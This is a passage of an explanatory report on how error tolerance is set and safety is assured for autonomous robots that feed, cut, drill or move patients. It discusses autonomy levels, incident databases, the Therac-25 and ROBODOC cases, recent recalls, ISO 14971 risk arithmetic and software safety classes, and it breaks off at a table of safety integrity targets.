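# Error tolerance and safety assurance for autonomous robots that act directly on patients

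## What counts as an autonomous robot acting on a patient, and what is being assured?

An autonomous robot that acts directly on a patient touches, moves, cuts, injects, feeds or supports a person, and chooses at least some of its own actions. Error tolerance is how often and how badly such a robot may go wrong before its use becomes unacceptable. Safety assurance is the work of showing that the robot stays within that limit. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk by a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, defines a wider class of devices, those that perform tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention". That class includes insulin pumps and software that reads scans. This report covers only the devices in that class that put moving hardware on or into a body.

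In January 2025 a robot arm fed a person whose spinal cord injury leaves very little movement in the head and neck. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *FEAST*, and tried it over five days in the homes of two people. This user cannot lean forward to take food from a fork, so the arm has to bring the fork inside the mouth, and the user cannot pull away from it.

The moving fork is a hazard, a potential source of harm, and harm here means injury or damage to a person's health. When the fork nears the user's face, the user is in a hazardous situation because the fork can now reach them, even if it never hurts them. These terms come from ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international risk-management standard usually called ISO 14971. The standard's own definition of harm, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy, also includes damage to property and the environment.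 The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect causes, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that follows. During the first meal in the *FEAST* trial, the robot arm picked up the drink in only three of seven attempts. Transport had damaged a printed marker on the mug's handle (the fault), so the robot could not locate the handle properly (the error) and its gripper missed (the failure), though nobody was harmed. After the researchers replaced the marker, all twelve later pick-ups succeeded.

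An error does not have to become a failure. *FEAST* anticipates that the camera might mistake a caregiver standing behind the user for the user. The software therefore accepts a head position only inside a zone that the researchers set for each scene. If it detects a head outside that zone, the robot enters a safe state, a condition that it can reach and hold without unacceptable risk to the patient.

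### Robots by what they do to the body

The TSolution One prepares bone for knee and hip implants. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the robot's planning software designs a procedure for the patient's anatomy and how the robot then mills the bone by itself. The surgeon is in charge, which during milling means watching the monitor and the cutting tool. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, the most active dental robots similarly reach the site in the mouth and drill the hole for the implant on their own, under a clinician's continuous supervision.

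The iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 is a needle robot that doctors use for prostate biopsy. It proposes where to sample, the urologist can change the plan and decides the final targets, and the robot then positions the needle guide and a stopper. Robots that draw blood or place a line also count as needle robots, and Agler lists automated vascular access as an example of device autonomy.

Lifting and positioning robots support a person's whole weight. RIBA, a research machine that the Japanese institute RIKEN presented in 2009, carries a person between bed and wheelchair in two padded arms while a caregiver steers it by touch. Rehabilitation robots move a patient's limbs. The Lokomat, a motorised leg frame over a treadmill, moves the legs in a walking pattern, and a therapist sets the speed and the amount of help.

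Feeding robots have been on sale for years. One is Obi, a table-top arm that scoops food from a bowl and carries it to the mouth. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) tested a new utensil on an Obi with residents of a care home. Commercial feeders wait for the user to trigger each bite. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) gives this as one reason few people have adopted them, because triggering is hard for users with cognitive disabilities and awkward in company. Robots that help people dress are closely related, but are still mostly laboratory machines.

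*FEAST* divides control between the user and the robot in a less obvious way. When the user asks for a bite, the robot proposes which piece of food to take and picks it up if the user presses nothing for ten seconds. By default, it approaches the face only after the user confirms and then opens their mouth. It seems right to treat silence as consent for picking up food but not for approaching the face.

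### Levels of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy describes how much of the deciding and acting it does without a person. Most of the field uses a scale that Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Medical robotics* by analogy with the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A remotely operated surgical robot |
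| 1 | Robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control while the robot guides or assists | Software limits on where an instrument may go; a leg device with balance control |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The human starts a specific task and the robot carries it out | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should run and the robot sews it |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies and the human selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts |
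| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" |
| 5 | Full autonomy | No human needed | A robot that performs an entire operation |

Lee and colleagues used a version of this scale to classify surgical robots cleared by the FDA. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, including 15 older machines that gained new clearances in that period. They placed 42 robots (86%) at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Their scale starts at Level 1, so the 42 probably include remotely operated machines that Yang and colleagues would put at Level 0.

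The Level 3 machines are the TSolution One, the Mona Lisa and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplant. The FDA first cleared the TSolution One in 2015 and the other two product lines in 2011. All three had clinical test data, compared with 13 of the 42 robots at Level 1.

High autonomy and machine learning also don't always go together. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and neither is at Level 3. The TSolution One mills bone by itself, but Lee and colleagues found no machine learning in its FDA documents or marketing. Agler describes a surgical system, Maestro, that uses machine learning for the modest task of tracking the instruments and moving the camera to keep them in view.

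No later count seems to exist. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on these figures and reports no Level 4 or Level 5 device in clinical use. *The robotic PIANO*, from October 2026, cites the same count, which does not include clearances since December 2023.

Not everyone accepts the grades. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling at Level 4 because the machine, not the hand, removes the tissue. They add that pacemakers work at Level 5 "in all but name". Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, also writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4. The dental review puts robots that drill the jaw at Level 2. Robots that cut bone along a plan a clinician has accepted have therefore been given three different grades.

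Level 4 looks too high under the wording of the original scale. That level requires the robot to make medical decisions, and a machine that executes an approved plan makes few of them. But Gumbs and colleagues have a point, because once the cutting starts a person can only watch and interrupt. The scale uses a single number for both the choice of plan and the movement of the tool.

The technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 avoids this problem by splitting autonomy into four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. In bone milling, software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, from July 2026, similarly argues that a single label can hide who approves an action and who can override it. Those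 facts matter more for safety than the autonomy level. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure, and a Level 2 robot near an artery may well warrant more concern than a Level 3 robot harvesting hair.

### Why patients differ from factory workers

A robot that acts on a patient is meant to make contact, so distance cannot be the main protection. A factory can fence off a robot or slow it down when somebody comes close, and the worker is awake, trained and able to step back.

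Patients can be very different from the alert adult assumed in factories, and a movement that suits one patient could injure another. *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of an earlier feeding robot with 13 people who need help with eating. Nine could not lean forward to a fork. Several had spasms, and one woman's spasms threw her towards the utensil. Another participant had a gag reflex that pressure on the tongue could set off, and could bite solid food only with the left molars.

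Objecting is also hard. A patient under anaesthetic cannot object at all, and a frail or confused one may not understand what the arm is about to do. Even a fully alert user can lose the means to object. The person with the spinal cord injury ran *FEAST* from a tablet, using a tracker that follows a reflective dot on the nose, and pointed out that the user can't see the screen while a tool is at the mouth. The system also has a physical emergency stop for the user and another for a researcher, and the researcher's may matter more when the user can barely move.

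### Reliability and safety

A robot is reliable if it performs as specified and safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. The two often go together, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. Feeding robots show how a system can have one without the other.

In one of the *Feel the Bite* experiments, 15 people without disabilities sat strapped into a wheelchair and imitated a sudden forward spasm while the robot approached. One version of the robot located the mouth once, at the start, and moved to that point. It worked as specified, so it kept advancing during the spasm as the person's head moved toward it. The other version tracked the mouth continuously, retreated at once and resumed only when it was safe. Because the spasms were imitated, the experiment cannot give an injury rate, but it does show that the first version's specification was dangerous.

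A second experiment shows the opposite divergence. One controller treated any contact as a completed bite and withdrew, much as a cautious factory rule would require. The robot therefore left the mouth as soon as the tongue pushed the fork, and participants found this controller the least satisfying of the four tested. Withdrawal is also not always the gentlest response. Jenamani and colleagues note that if a spasm comes while the utensil is in the mouth, a human caregiver moves with the spasm to avoid injury.

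Designers sometimes have to trade one property against the other. *WAFFLE* (2025) uses signals from wearable sensors to time each bite, making the arm proceed or stop. In early tests, people accidentally stopped the robot by opening their mouths as the food came close. For the home trial, the designers made the arm finish its movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This presumably made meals go more smoothly, but a wearer who wanted to stop the arm within that distance could no longer do so through the sensors and had to rely on the other safety features the arm inherited from *FEAST*.

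Success rates measure reliability rather than safety. *FEAST* completed 70 of 76 bite transfers, but a failed transfer may only mean that the user misses a mouthful, and the robot could still have pressed too hard during a successful one.

### Learned, locked and adaptive systems

The robot in *Feel the Bite* uses a partly learned policy, meaning that part of its rule for choosing actions was trained from data and not written by hand. A classifier labels each contact as a bite, a push of the tongue, a spasm or an accidental bump, and the label determines whether the arm yields or holds its course. Jenamani and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,072 contacts from six people, none of whom had a mobility limitation. On new people in a less controlled setting, it scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Tuning it with about ten examples of each kind of contact from each person raised the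 score to 0.77. The comfort ratings for the four controllers do not reflect the classifier's mistakes, because the researchers gave every controller the true type of contact.

A locked system keeps the same logic after release, while an adaptive one changes its logic during use. The robot would be locked if its makers tuned the classifier to a new user and then froze it, but adaptive if the classifier kept adjusting at every meal. In the adaptive case, last month's tests would have been run on a slightly different machine. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) reported that the medical systems it examined were all locked, and warned that learning during operation would make a system harder to verify.

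Developers ultimately have to defend a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument depends heavily on that use. In the *FEAST* trial, researchers entered the table height and expected head position for each new scene and kept an emergency stop within reach. They stepped in 18 times over six meals, mostly because of hardware and network problems. A safety case based on those six meals would cover home use with a researcher in the room, but a family that wanted to use the arm alone would need a separate one.

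## How have medical robots harmed patients so far?

Most of the evidence on harm from medical robots concerns surgical robots that a surgeon controls, especially the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, and instruments inside the patient copy the surgeon's hand movements. These robots have little or no autonomy, but their record is relevant to autonomous robots, which have the same kinds of arms, cables and power supplies and will fail in some of the same ways.

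### Surgical robots from 2000 to 2013

The FDA keeps a public database of suspected device problems called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report to it, and clinicians and patients can also report voluntarily. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a report can concern a death or injury to which a device may have contributed, or a malfunction that could lead to death or injury if it happened again. Many reports therefore describe events that harmed nobody.

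Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013. Their software extracted the type of operation, the failure and the surgical team's response from the free-text descriptions, and they checked its output by hand. They found 10,624 events involving surgical robots, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period, so there were about six reports per thousand operations.

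The researchers sorted the malfunctions by kind. Some reports fall into more than one row.

| What went wrong | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Operations converted to a non-robotic technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing, or damage to the instrument's tip cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of an instrument | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
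| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |
| Other, such as damaged cables | 5,092 | 55 | 1 | 62 |

Arcing caused the most injuries. Many instruments use electric current to cut or seal tissue, and if the tip cover has a hole, the current can jump to tissue the surgeon didn't mean to touch.

Some of the 1,078 reports of unintended operation describe robot movements that the surgeon had not commanded and could not stop. Others describe instruments that the system failed to recognise or that did not work, so the total does not show how often robots moved on their own.

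A system error occurs when the robot's safety checks detect a problem that the robot cannot clear, so the team has to restart it or stop using it. Few patients were hurt, but in 62% of these cases the surgeon finished the operation another way. Stopping protected patients from a faulty robot but left the team with an unfinished operation.

Only five of the 144 death reports mentioned a malfunction. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports made before 2013. The reporters blamed the inherent risks of surgery in 43, the patient's health in ten and staff mistakes in six. The other 27 gave no usable cause. By contrast, 254 of the 410 injury reports from those years involved a malfunction.

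One injury during chest surgery shows how hard it can be to name a single cause. An electronic component failed and the robot raised an unrecoverable error. The team had too little training for this, and the surgeon chose to control the camera by hand rather than abandon the robot. The operation ran very long, the carbon dioxide holding the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured.

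### What has changed since 2013

From January 2015 to June 2025, MAUDE received 66,651 reports about da Vinci systems, which were used in an estimated 15.9 million operations over that period. That is about 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55 injuries and three deaths. From 2000 to 2013, there were about 610 reports per 100,000 operations, including 80 injuries and eight deaths.

The two sets of figures probably have different denominators, so the large improvement they suggest may not be real. Alemzadeh and colleagues divided by operations in the United States. The 15.9 million is more likely a worldwide number, since UroToday's *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (2025) gives 1,835,192 operations worldwide in 2022 with just two da Vinci models. Hospitals abroad probably send fewer reports to the American regulator, which would lower the rate even if the robots were no safer.

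The 2022 figure comes from a study in which the urologist Marco Paciotti used Intuitive's own database to count operations, troubleshooting alerts, aborted procedures and conversions. This is a better kind of study because it did not rely on people choosing to file reports, and the number of uses was known. However, it did not count injuries, and the data belong to the manufacturer. In *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025) pooled the published studies of technical failures. They concluded that injuries are uncommon but noted that data on how often the system malfunctions remain limited. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still treats the 2000 to 2013 analysis as the most comprehensive.

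Researchers have also begun to study robots for bone surgery, where hardware failures are again the most common problem. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (2024), Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues found 546 events in MAUDE reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation. In *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (2026), Rowe and Rowe found 140 reports on joint-replacement robots between July 2012 and December 2025.

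Reports of problems with medical devices that use machine learning are increasing, but few of them can involve robots. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counts more than 1,460 events for such devices from 2015 to 2024, about 92% of them malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Only two of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues examined had machine-learning features, so these figures provide almost no information about learned policies that move hardware.

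### The Therac-25

The best-documented case of software injuring patients is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). A computer set up the machine and fired the beam, though the machine was not a robot arm. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died as a result. The accidents predate the MAUDE data, which begin in 1993. Nancy Leveson, who later worked on the MAUDE study with Alemzadeh, reconstructed them with Clark Turner in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

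The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. In electron mode, it spread a weak beam with magnets. In X-ray mode, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which absorbed the electrons and gave off X-rays. A turntable moved the parts for each mode into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam could fire with no target in front of it.

In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine overdosed two patients after the operator quickly corrected a typing mistake. In the first case, the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software was already setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it did not register changes made during that time. The screen showed the corrected prescription, but the machine was set up for a mixture of the two modes.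 After a burst of radiation, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain. The operator pressed a key to proceed, as operators often did after the machine's frequent minor faults, and the patient received a second burst. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later estimates put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

This fault occurred only when the operator typed the edit quickly, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce it. The hospital's physicist and the operator eventually reproduced it by practising the edit until they could do it fast enough.

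The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the software skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever the counter was at zero. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those times.

The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if parts were out of place. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from older machines. The editing fault later turned up in the Therac-20 too, where it blew fuses but hurt nobody.

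AECL also had several warnings. Each hospital thought its case was the only one, and only AECL was in a position to connect them. After the first accident, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and the company answered that it could not. After the second, in Ontario, its engineers suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. They could not reproduce the failure, but they modified the switch and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When the hospital in Yakima reported a first injury, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. After the first overdose in Texas, it suggested an electric shock as the cause.

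### Robots that cut bone or move legs

ROBODOC, the forerunner of the TSolution One, has the closest thing to a long track record of any robot that cuts by itself. A surgeon planned the operation on a scan and fixed the patient's thigh bone to the machine, which then milled the cavity for a hip implant. German hospitals used it widely from the mid-1990s. In the early 2000s, former patients complained of limping and pain, many sued, and the hospitals stopped using the robot.

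A randomised trial gives their complaints some support. Honl and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement*, assigned 74 patients to ROBODOC and 80 to surgery by hand. System failures forced the surgeons to finish 13 of the 74 robotic operations manually. Among the 61 patients whose operations the robot completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with three of the 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, and in all eight the surgeons found torn tendons in a muscle that steadies the hip.

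The most likely explanation is that the cutter needed more room than a surgeon's hand tools, and making that room damaged muscle. The robot may therefore have accurately milled the cavity its designers had specified and still left the patient worse off, because the injury was in the tissue around the bone.

The courts did not settle whether the robot was defective. In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks. The patient still lost because she had suffered nerve damage, a risk her doctors had disclosed.

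Powered exoskeletons are motorised frames that let people with paralysed legs stand and walk. When the FDA authorised the first one, the ReWalk, in 2014, it listed falls, pressure sores, soft-tissue injury and unexpected movement among the risks. *Description of two fractures during the use of a powered exoskeleton* (Van Herpen et al., 2019) reports that bones can also break. Paralysed legs lose bone density, and many users have little feeling in them, so a frame that is slightly out of line with the knee or ankle could overload a bone without the wearer noticing. Case reports like these don't show how often the injury happens.

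### Recent recalls and safety notices

A recall means a device has a problem that could hurt patients, whether or not it has. The FDA puts recalls in three classes, and Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The recent recalls below are all Class II, which means the problem may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that the chance of serious harm is remote.

Two of them involve arms that move when they should not, and both concern Johnson & Johnson companies. MONARCH is a robot that guides a thin camera into the lungs. During set-up, staff select which side of the patient it will work on. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MONARCH Platform, Bronchoscopy* (2026), if the application restarts after staff select a side but before they load the camera, the selection resets to "left", even if they chose "right". The arm may then move to the wrong side and hit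 the patient or the breathing tube. As with the Therac-25, the machine acts on a different setting from the one staff entered. The recall covers 173 systems. Until a software update arrives, the company's remedy is a full restart, which forces staff to select the side again.

The other is the VELYS, a robot for knee replacement. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Velys Enabling Tech RoboticAssist Station* (2026) describes a software problem in the controller that may move the arm unintentionally while the surgeon prepares the bone. In July 2026 the manufacturer told hospitals to quarantine 29 stations immediately. The FDA lists the cause as still under investigation.

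Power supply faults are a recurring problem. In August 2024, the manufacturer of MONARCH warned that a weakness in some power cords could cause a short circuit and shut the system down, as the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Monarch Platform* (2024) records. A backup battery may run the system long enough for a safe shutdown, but the doctor may still have to prolong the procedure or finish it another way.

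*Citizen Petition* (2026), filed with the FDA in February, makes a more serious allegation about the newest da Vinci, the da Vinci 5, and asks for a Class I recall. It cites a December 2024 letter in which Intuitive told customers that fluctuations in a hospital's power supply could interrupt the system repeatedly and damage its circuit boards. On this model, the pump that keeps the abdomen inflated shares the tower's power supply, so a power failure could take away the surgeon's view, control of the instruments and working space all at once.

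The petitioners write as advocates, and they offer little evidence of how often the problem occurs. Their keyword search of MAUDE found 50 reports on the da Vinci 5 received since January 2025, and they judged that at least 17, and possibly 35, involved this problem. In several of the excerpted reports, the team switched to ordinary keyhole surgery or to another robot. Such a switch is a real burden on a patient under anaesthetic, but it is much less serious than the deaths that the petition warns of.

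Medtronic warned that an air leak could cause its Mazor X spine robot to detach from the operating table and fall on the patient. *Medtronic files safety warning in UK over robotic system*, in Becker's Hospital Review, mentions seven complaints of the device detaching. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Versius Surgical System US* (2026) covers two surgeon's consoles that left the factory with Secure Boot switched off. Secure Boot allows only genuine software to start.

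### The limits of incident data

MAUDE misses most malfunctions. Alemzadeh and colleagues found malfunction reports for 0.46% of operations, while hospitals that published their own figures averaged about 3%. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports, so the account of what went wrong usually comes from the company that sold the machine. The labels are also unreliable, since 160 reports filed as "malfunction" or "other" described injuries.

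Reporting habits also change. Reports of broken instruments rose sharply after mid-2012, around the time the manufacturer changed its reporting practice, and press coverage in early 2013 probably prompted more. In 2013 there was about one report per hundred operations, roughly double the earlier average, but the rate of injuries and deaths barely changed.

Report counts are not enough to compare the safety of robots unless we also know how often each robot was used. Rowe and Rowe found 46 Australian reports for the ROSA robot, 45 for the MAKO and one for the VELYS. The single VELYS report could mean that the robot is very safe or that surgeons have hardly used it.

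Causes are often missing too. MHRA's *Field Safety Notices* (2026), the British regulator's weekly list, includes a notice in May for the da Vinci 5's tower without giving a reason. The following week's list includes one for another da Vinci model, also without a reason.

A surgeon was controlling the robot in nearly all of these events, which is the biggest gap in the evidence about autonomous robots. Robots that feed people or draw blood by themselves have been used too little to build up a comparable record, so a lack of reported injuries from them is weak evidence of safety.

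### What more autonomy would change

Component failures cause most of the recorded injuries from surgical robots, and autonomy would do little to prevent them, since cables fray at the same rate whether a surgeon or software controls the robot. A failure could do more harm in an autonomous robot, which has to detect that its camera image has become unreliable, whereas a surgeon stops at once when the picture blurs. An autonomous robot also needs more sensors, each of which can fail.

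Software faults would probably become more common and more dangerous if software made more of the decisions. When a surgeon steers the robot, they can often notice and correct a wrong movement, although the VELYS recall shows that software can move an arm even with a surgeon present. With less control by the surgeon, a fault is more likely to reach the patient unless the designers keep independent safeguards of the kind that AECL left out.

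Autonomy could help most by preventing use errors, such as accidentally cutting an artery or moving the console's controls the wrong way. These errors may be more common than the reports suggest, since people are less likely to report a mistake than a device fault to a database about devices. But autonomy would not stop staff from positioning a patient badly, which reporters blamed for 17 of the 410 injuries mentioned earlier. It would also make planning mistakes matter more, because the robot would carry out a bad plan precisely.

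Greater autonomy would probably increase timing errors between person and machine. The Therac-25's operator corrected a setting during the eight seconds when the software was not checking for changes, and MONARCH's software can discard a choice that staff believe they have already made. Both faults arose where a person handed a task to the machine. A more autonomous robot has more of these handovers, including handovers back to a person when it stops and needs help. Someone who has only been watching may first have to work out where the instruments were when the screen went dark, which a surgeon who had been steering would already know.

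## How is the tolerable rate of error set?

No international standard sets a limit on how often a medical robot may injure a patient. ISO 14971 describes how manufacturers should arrive at a limit but leaves the choice of limit to them. Intertek's *Understanding the Importance of ISO 14971* (2011) explains that the standard has to be generic because it covers every kind of device, so each organisation must decide what is appropriate for its own products.

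### Who chooses the limit

According to *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022), a company's top management sets the policy for choosing the limit. The policy has to reflect regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected. The development team then writes the device's criteria into its plan before estimating any risks, which makes it harder to move the limit once the results are in.

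The team lists the hazardous situations the device could create, including those caused by faults and foreseeable misuse. For each one, it estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Companies often plot the results on a chart of severity against probability and mark the combinations they will accept. BSI's *Medical device risk management by ISO 14971* cautions that the chart is not enough, because the criteria must also account for regulations and standards. The team must consider mild harms as well as the worst ones, because a feeding robot might bruise lips so often that the bruises are a greater risk than throat injuries.

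If a risk is too high, the standard sets an order of preference for reducing it. The best option is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible, such as a soft spoon in place of a metal fork. Next come protective measures, such as a force limiter or an alarm, and then warnings and training. If further reduction is not practicable, the company may weigh the remaining risk against the benefit. A cancer operation can therefore justify a risk that would be intolerable in a robot that feeds patients. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the company has to change the design, narrow the intended use (for example, by excluding vulnerable patients) or abandon the device. It must also judge all the remaining risks together, because several small risks can add up to a large one.

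Companies applying this process reach very different limits. MEDTEQ's *ISO 14971*, an auditor's blog post, reports that some companies want the probability of a high-severity event to be below one in a million per year, while others accept one event in 100,000 uses. When converted to the same time scale, the two limits differ by a factor of about 1,000.

A limit on the rate of serious injury means little unless the company says what it is counting, because the choice of unit can hide a large difference in risk. Suppose the limit for a feeding robot is one serious injury per million "uses", and each user takes 30 bites at each of three meals a day. A robot at that limit would seriously injure about one user in 900 each year if a use is a meal, but about one in 30 if a use is a bite.

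Regulators can reject a company's reasoning, but they don't necessarily specify a tolerable error rate. Agler advises developers to reduce the new risks of autonomy "to an acceptable level" but does not say what that level is.

### From tolerable harm to tolerable failure

A limit on harm does not yet tell an engineer how reliable the robot must be, because most failures hurt nobody. ISO 14971 allows manufacturers to split the probability of harm into two parts:

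P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. Splitting the probability of harm this way is optional, but it lets a designer work backwards from the harm.

As an example with invented numbers, a company that makes a feeding robot tolerates serious harm in one of every million meals. The hazardous situation is the arm pressing too hard at the mouth, which causes serious injury one time in 100, so P2 is 0.01. P1 can then be at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001, which means the arm can press too hard in at most one meal in 10,000.

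A runtime monitor, a separate component that can block the robot's actions, allows the controller to fail more often. If the monitor catches 99% of the controller's failures, only one in 100 becomes a hazardous situation. The controller may then fail once in 100 meals if one hazardous situation in 10,000 meals is tolerable.

That calculation assumes that the monitor works normally whenever the controller fails. A common-cause failure breaks this assumption by disabling both at once. If 5% of controller failures also disable the monitor, the share that gets through is:

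0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595

The controller may now fail in at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.0595 of meals, or about one in 600. The 5% of shared failures makes the requirement six times stricter.

Improving the monitor would barely help, because the shared failures would still get through. Even a perfect monitor would raise the allowance only to one in 500, while cutting the shared failures from 5% to 1% would raise it to about one in 200. The designer should therefore look first for whatever the two components have in common, such as a camera or a power supply. Shared training data can also be a common cause, because a controller and a monitor trained on the same patients may both misjudge an unusual patient.

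P2 varies with the patient. If the same push would seriously injure a frail person one time in ten, every allowance above becomes ten times stricter. P2 is also hard to measure, because an experiment that pressed a fork into people's mouths hard enough to injure some of them would be unethical. A cautious manufacturer may have to assume that every hazardous situation causes harm, which would set P2 at 1 and limit P1 to one in a million.

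### Why software resists this arithmetic

Engineers can test a thousand switches and count how many wear out, but software does not wear out. A software fault causes a failure when particular conditions occur, so the probability of failure is the probability of those conditions. The Therac-25's editing fault caused failures only when the operator corrected an entry quickly, so failures presumably became more likely as operators gained practice.

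Counting software defects does not give a failure rate. The Johner Institute cites an estimate of more than a million defects in Windows XP, which still ran for an average of 300 hours between failures. Most of the defects were in code that rarely ran or did little damage when it ran.

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, said that experts had not agreed on how to calculate the probability of software failure, and it required manufacturers to assume a probability of 100%. Taken literally, this would make the risk of much medical software unacceptable, because every possible malfunction would be treated as certain. The current text, amended in 2015, keeps the assumption only for sorting software into safety classes.

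For estimating risk, the Johner Institute suggests that new software should fail in no more than one in 100 uses if its makers follow good practice and test nearly all of the code. It expects software with a record of successful use to do at least ten times better. These are a consultancy's rules of thumb, but they are a useful check on the feeding robot. A failure rate of one in 100 is just low enough if the robot's monitor is fully independent, but six times too high if 5% of failures are shared.

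Error rates are easier to estimate for learned policies, since a developer can run one on thousands of test cases and count its mistakes, but the result is harder to trust because it applies only to patients and conditions like those in the test. In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the consultancy NSF, praises the specification's table of hazards but finds that the specification rarely explains "how much or how to measure". For example, it lists sample size and detecting changes in data as concerns but doesn't develop either.

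NSF adds that the specification best suits systems with a limited range of outputs and a known right answer. A classifier that labels contact with a fork fits that description better than a policy that chooses each movement of a robot arm. According to its abstract (ISO, 2026), the specification also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it gives no direct guidance on robots that plan their actions with such models.

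### Software safety classes

IEC 62304 avoids failure rates by asking what a failure could do. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, summarises the classes:

| Class | What a software failure could cause |
|---|---|
| A | No injury or damage to health |
| B | Injury, but not serious injury |
| C | Death or serious injury |

The software's safety class determines how much work the developer must do to specify, design and test it. The class does not set a permitted failure rate, and a class C label is not evidence that failures are rare.

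All software starts in class C. Under the 2015 amendment, the manufacturer then asks whether a software failure could create a hazardous situation and how well what LDRA calls "risk control measures external to the software" would contain it. Suppose a feeding robot has a mechanical clutch that slips before the arm can press hard enough to cause serious injury. The clutch could justify moving the control software from class C to class B, if the manufacturer can show that it works.

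The FDA treats the same clutch differently. Its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) asks for more extensive documentation if a software flaw could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. The FDA assesses that risk before taking protective measures into account, so the clutch would not reduce the documentation required. This approach seems more prudent for a new kind of robot, because otherwise a mistaken belief that the clutch prevents harm would lead to both weaker software and less scrutiny of it.

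A draft second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the classes with two levels, the higher of which combines B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group had dealt with nearly 1,500 comments and was preparing a second committee draft, and that the new edition might not be published until 2029.

### Target rates for safety functions

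Some parts of a robot have numerical targets for their safety functions, which are specific protective actions such as cutting power to the motors when someone presses the emergency stop. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL). ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machinery, uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. For functions in frequent or continuous use, both scales limit the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

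| Fewer than one dangerous failure in | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
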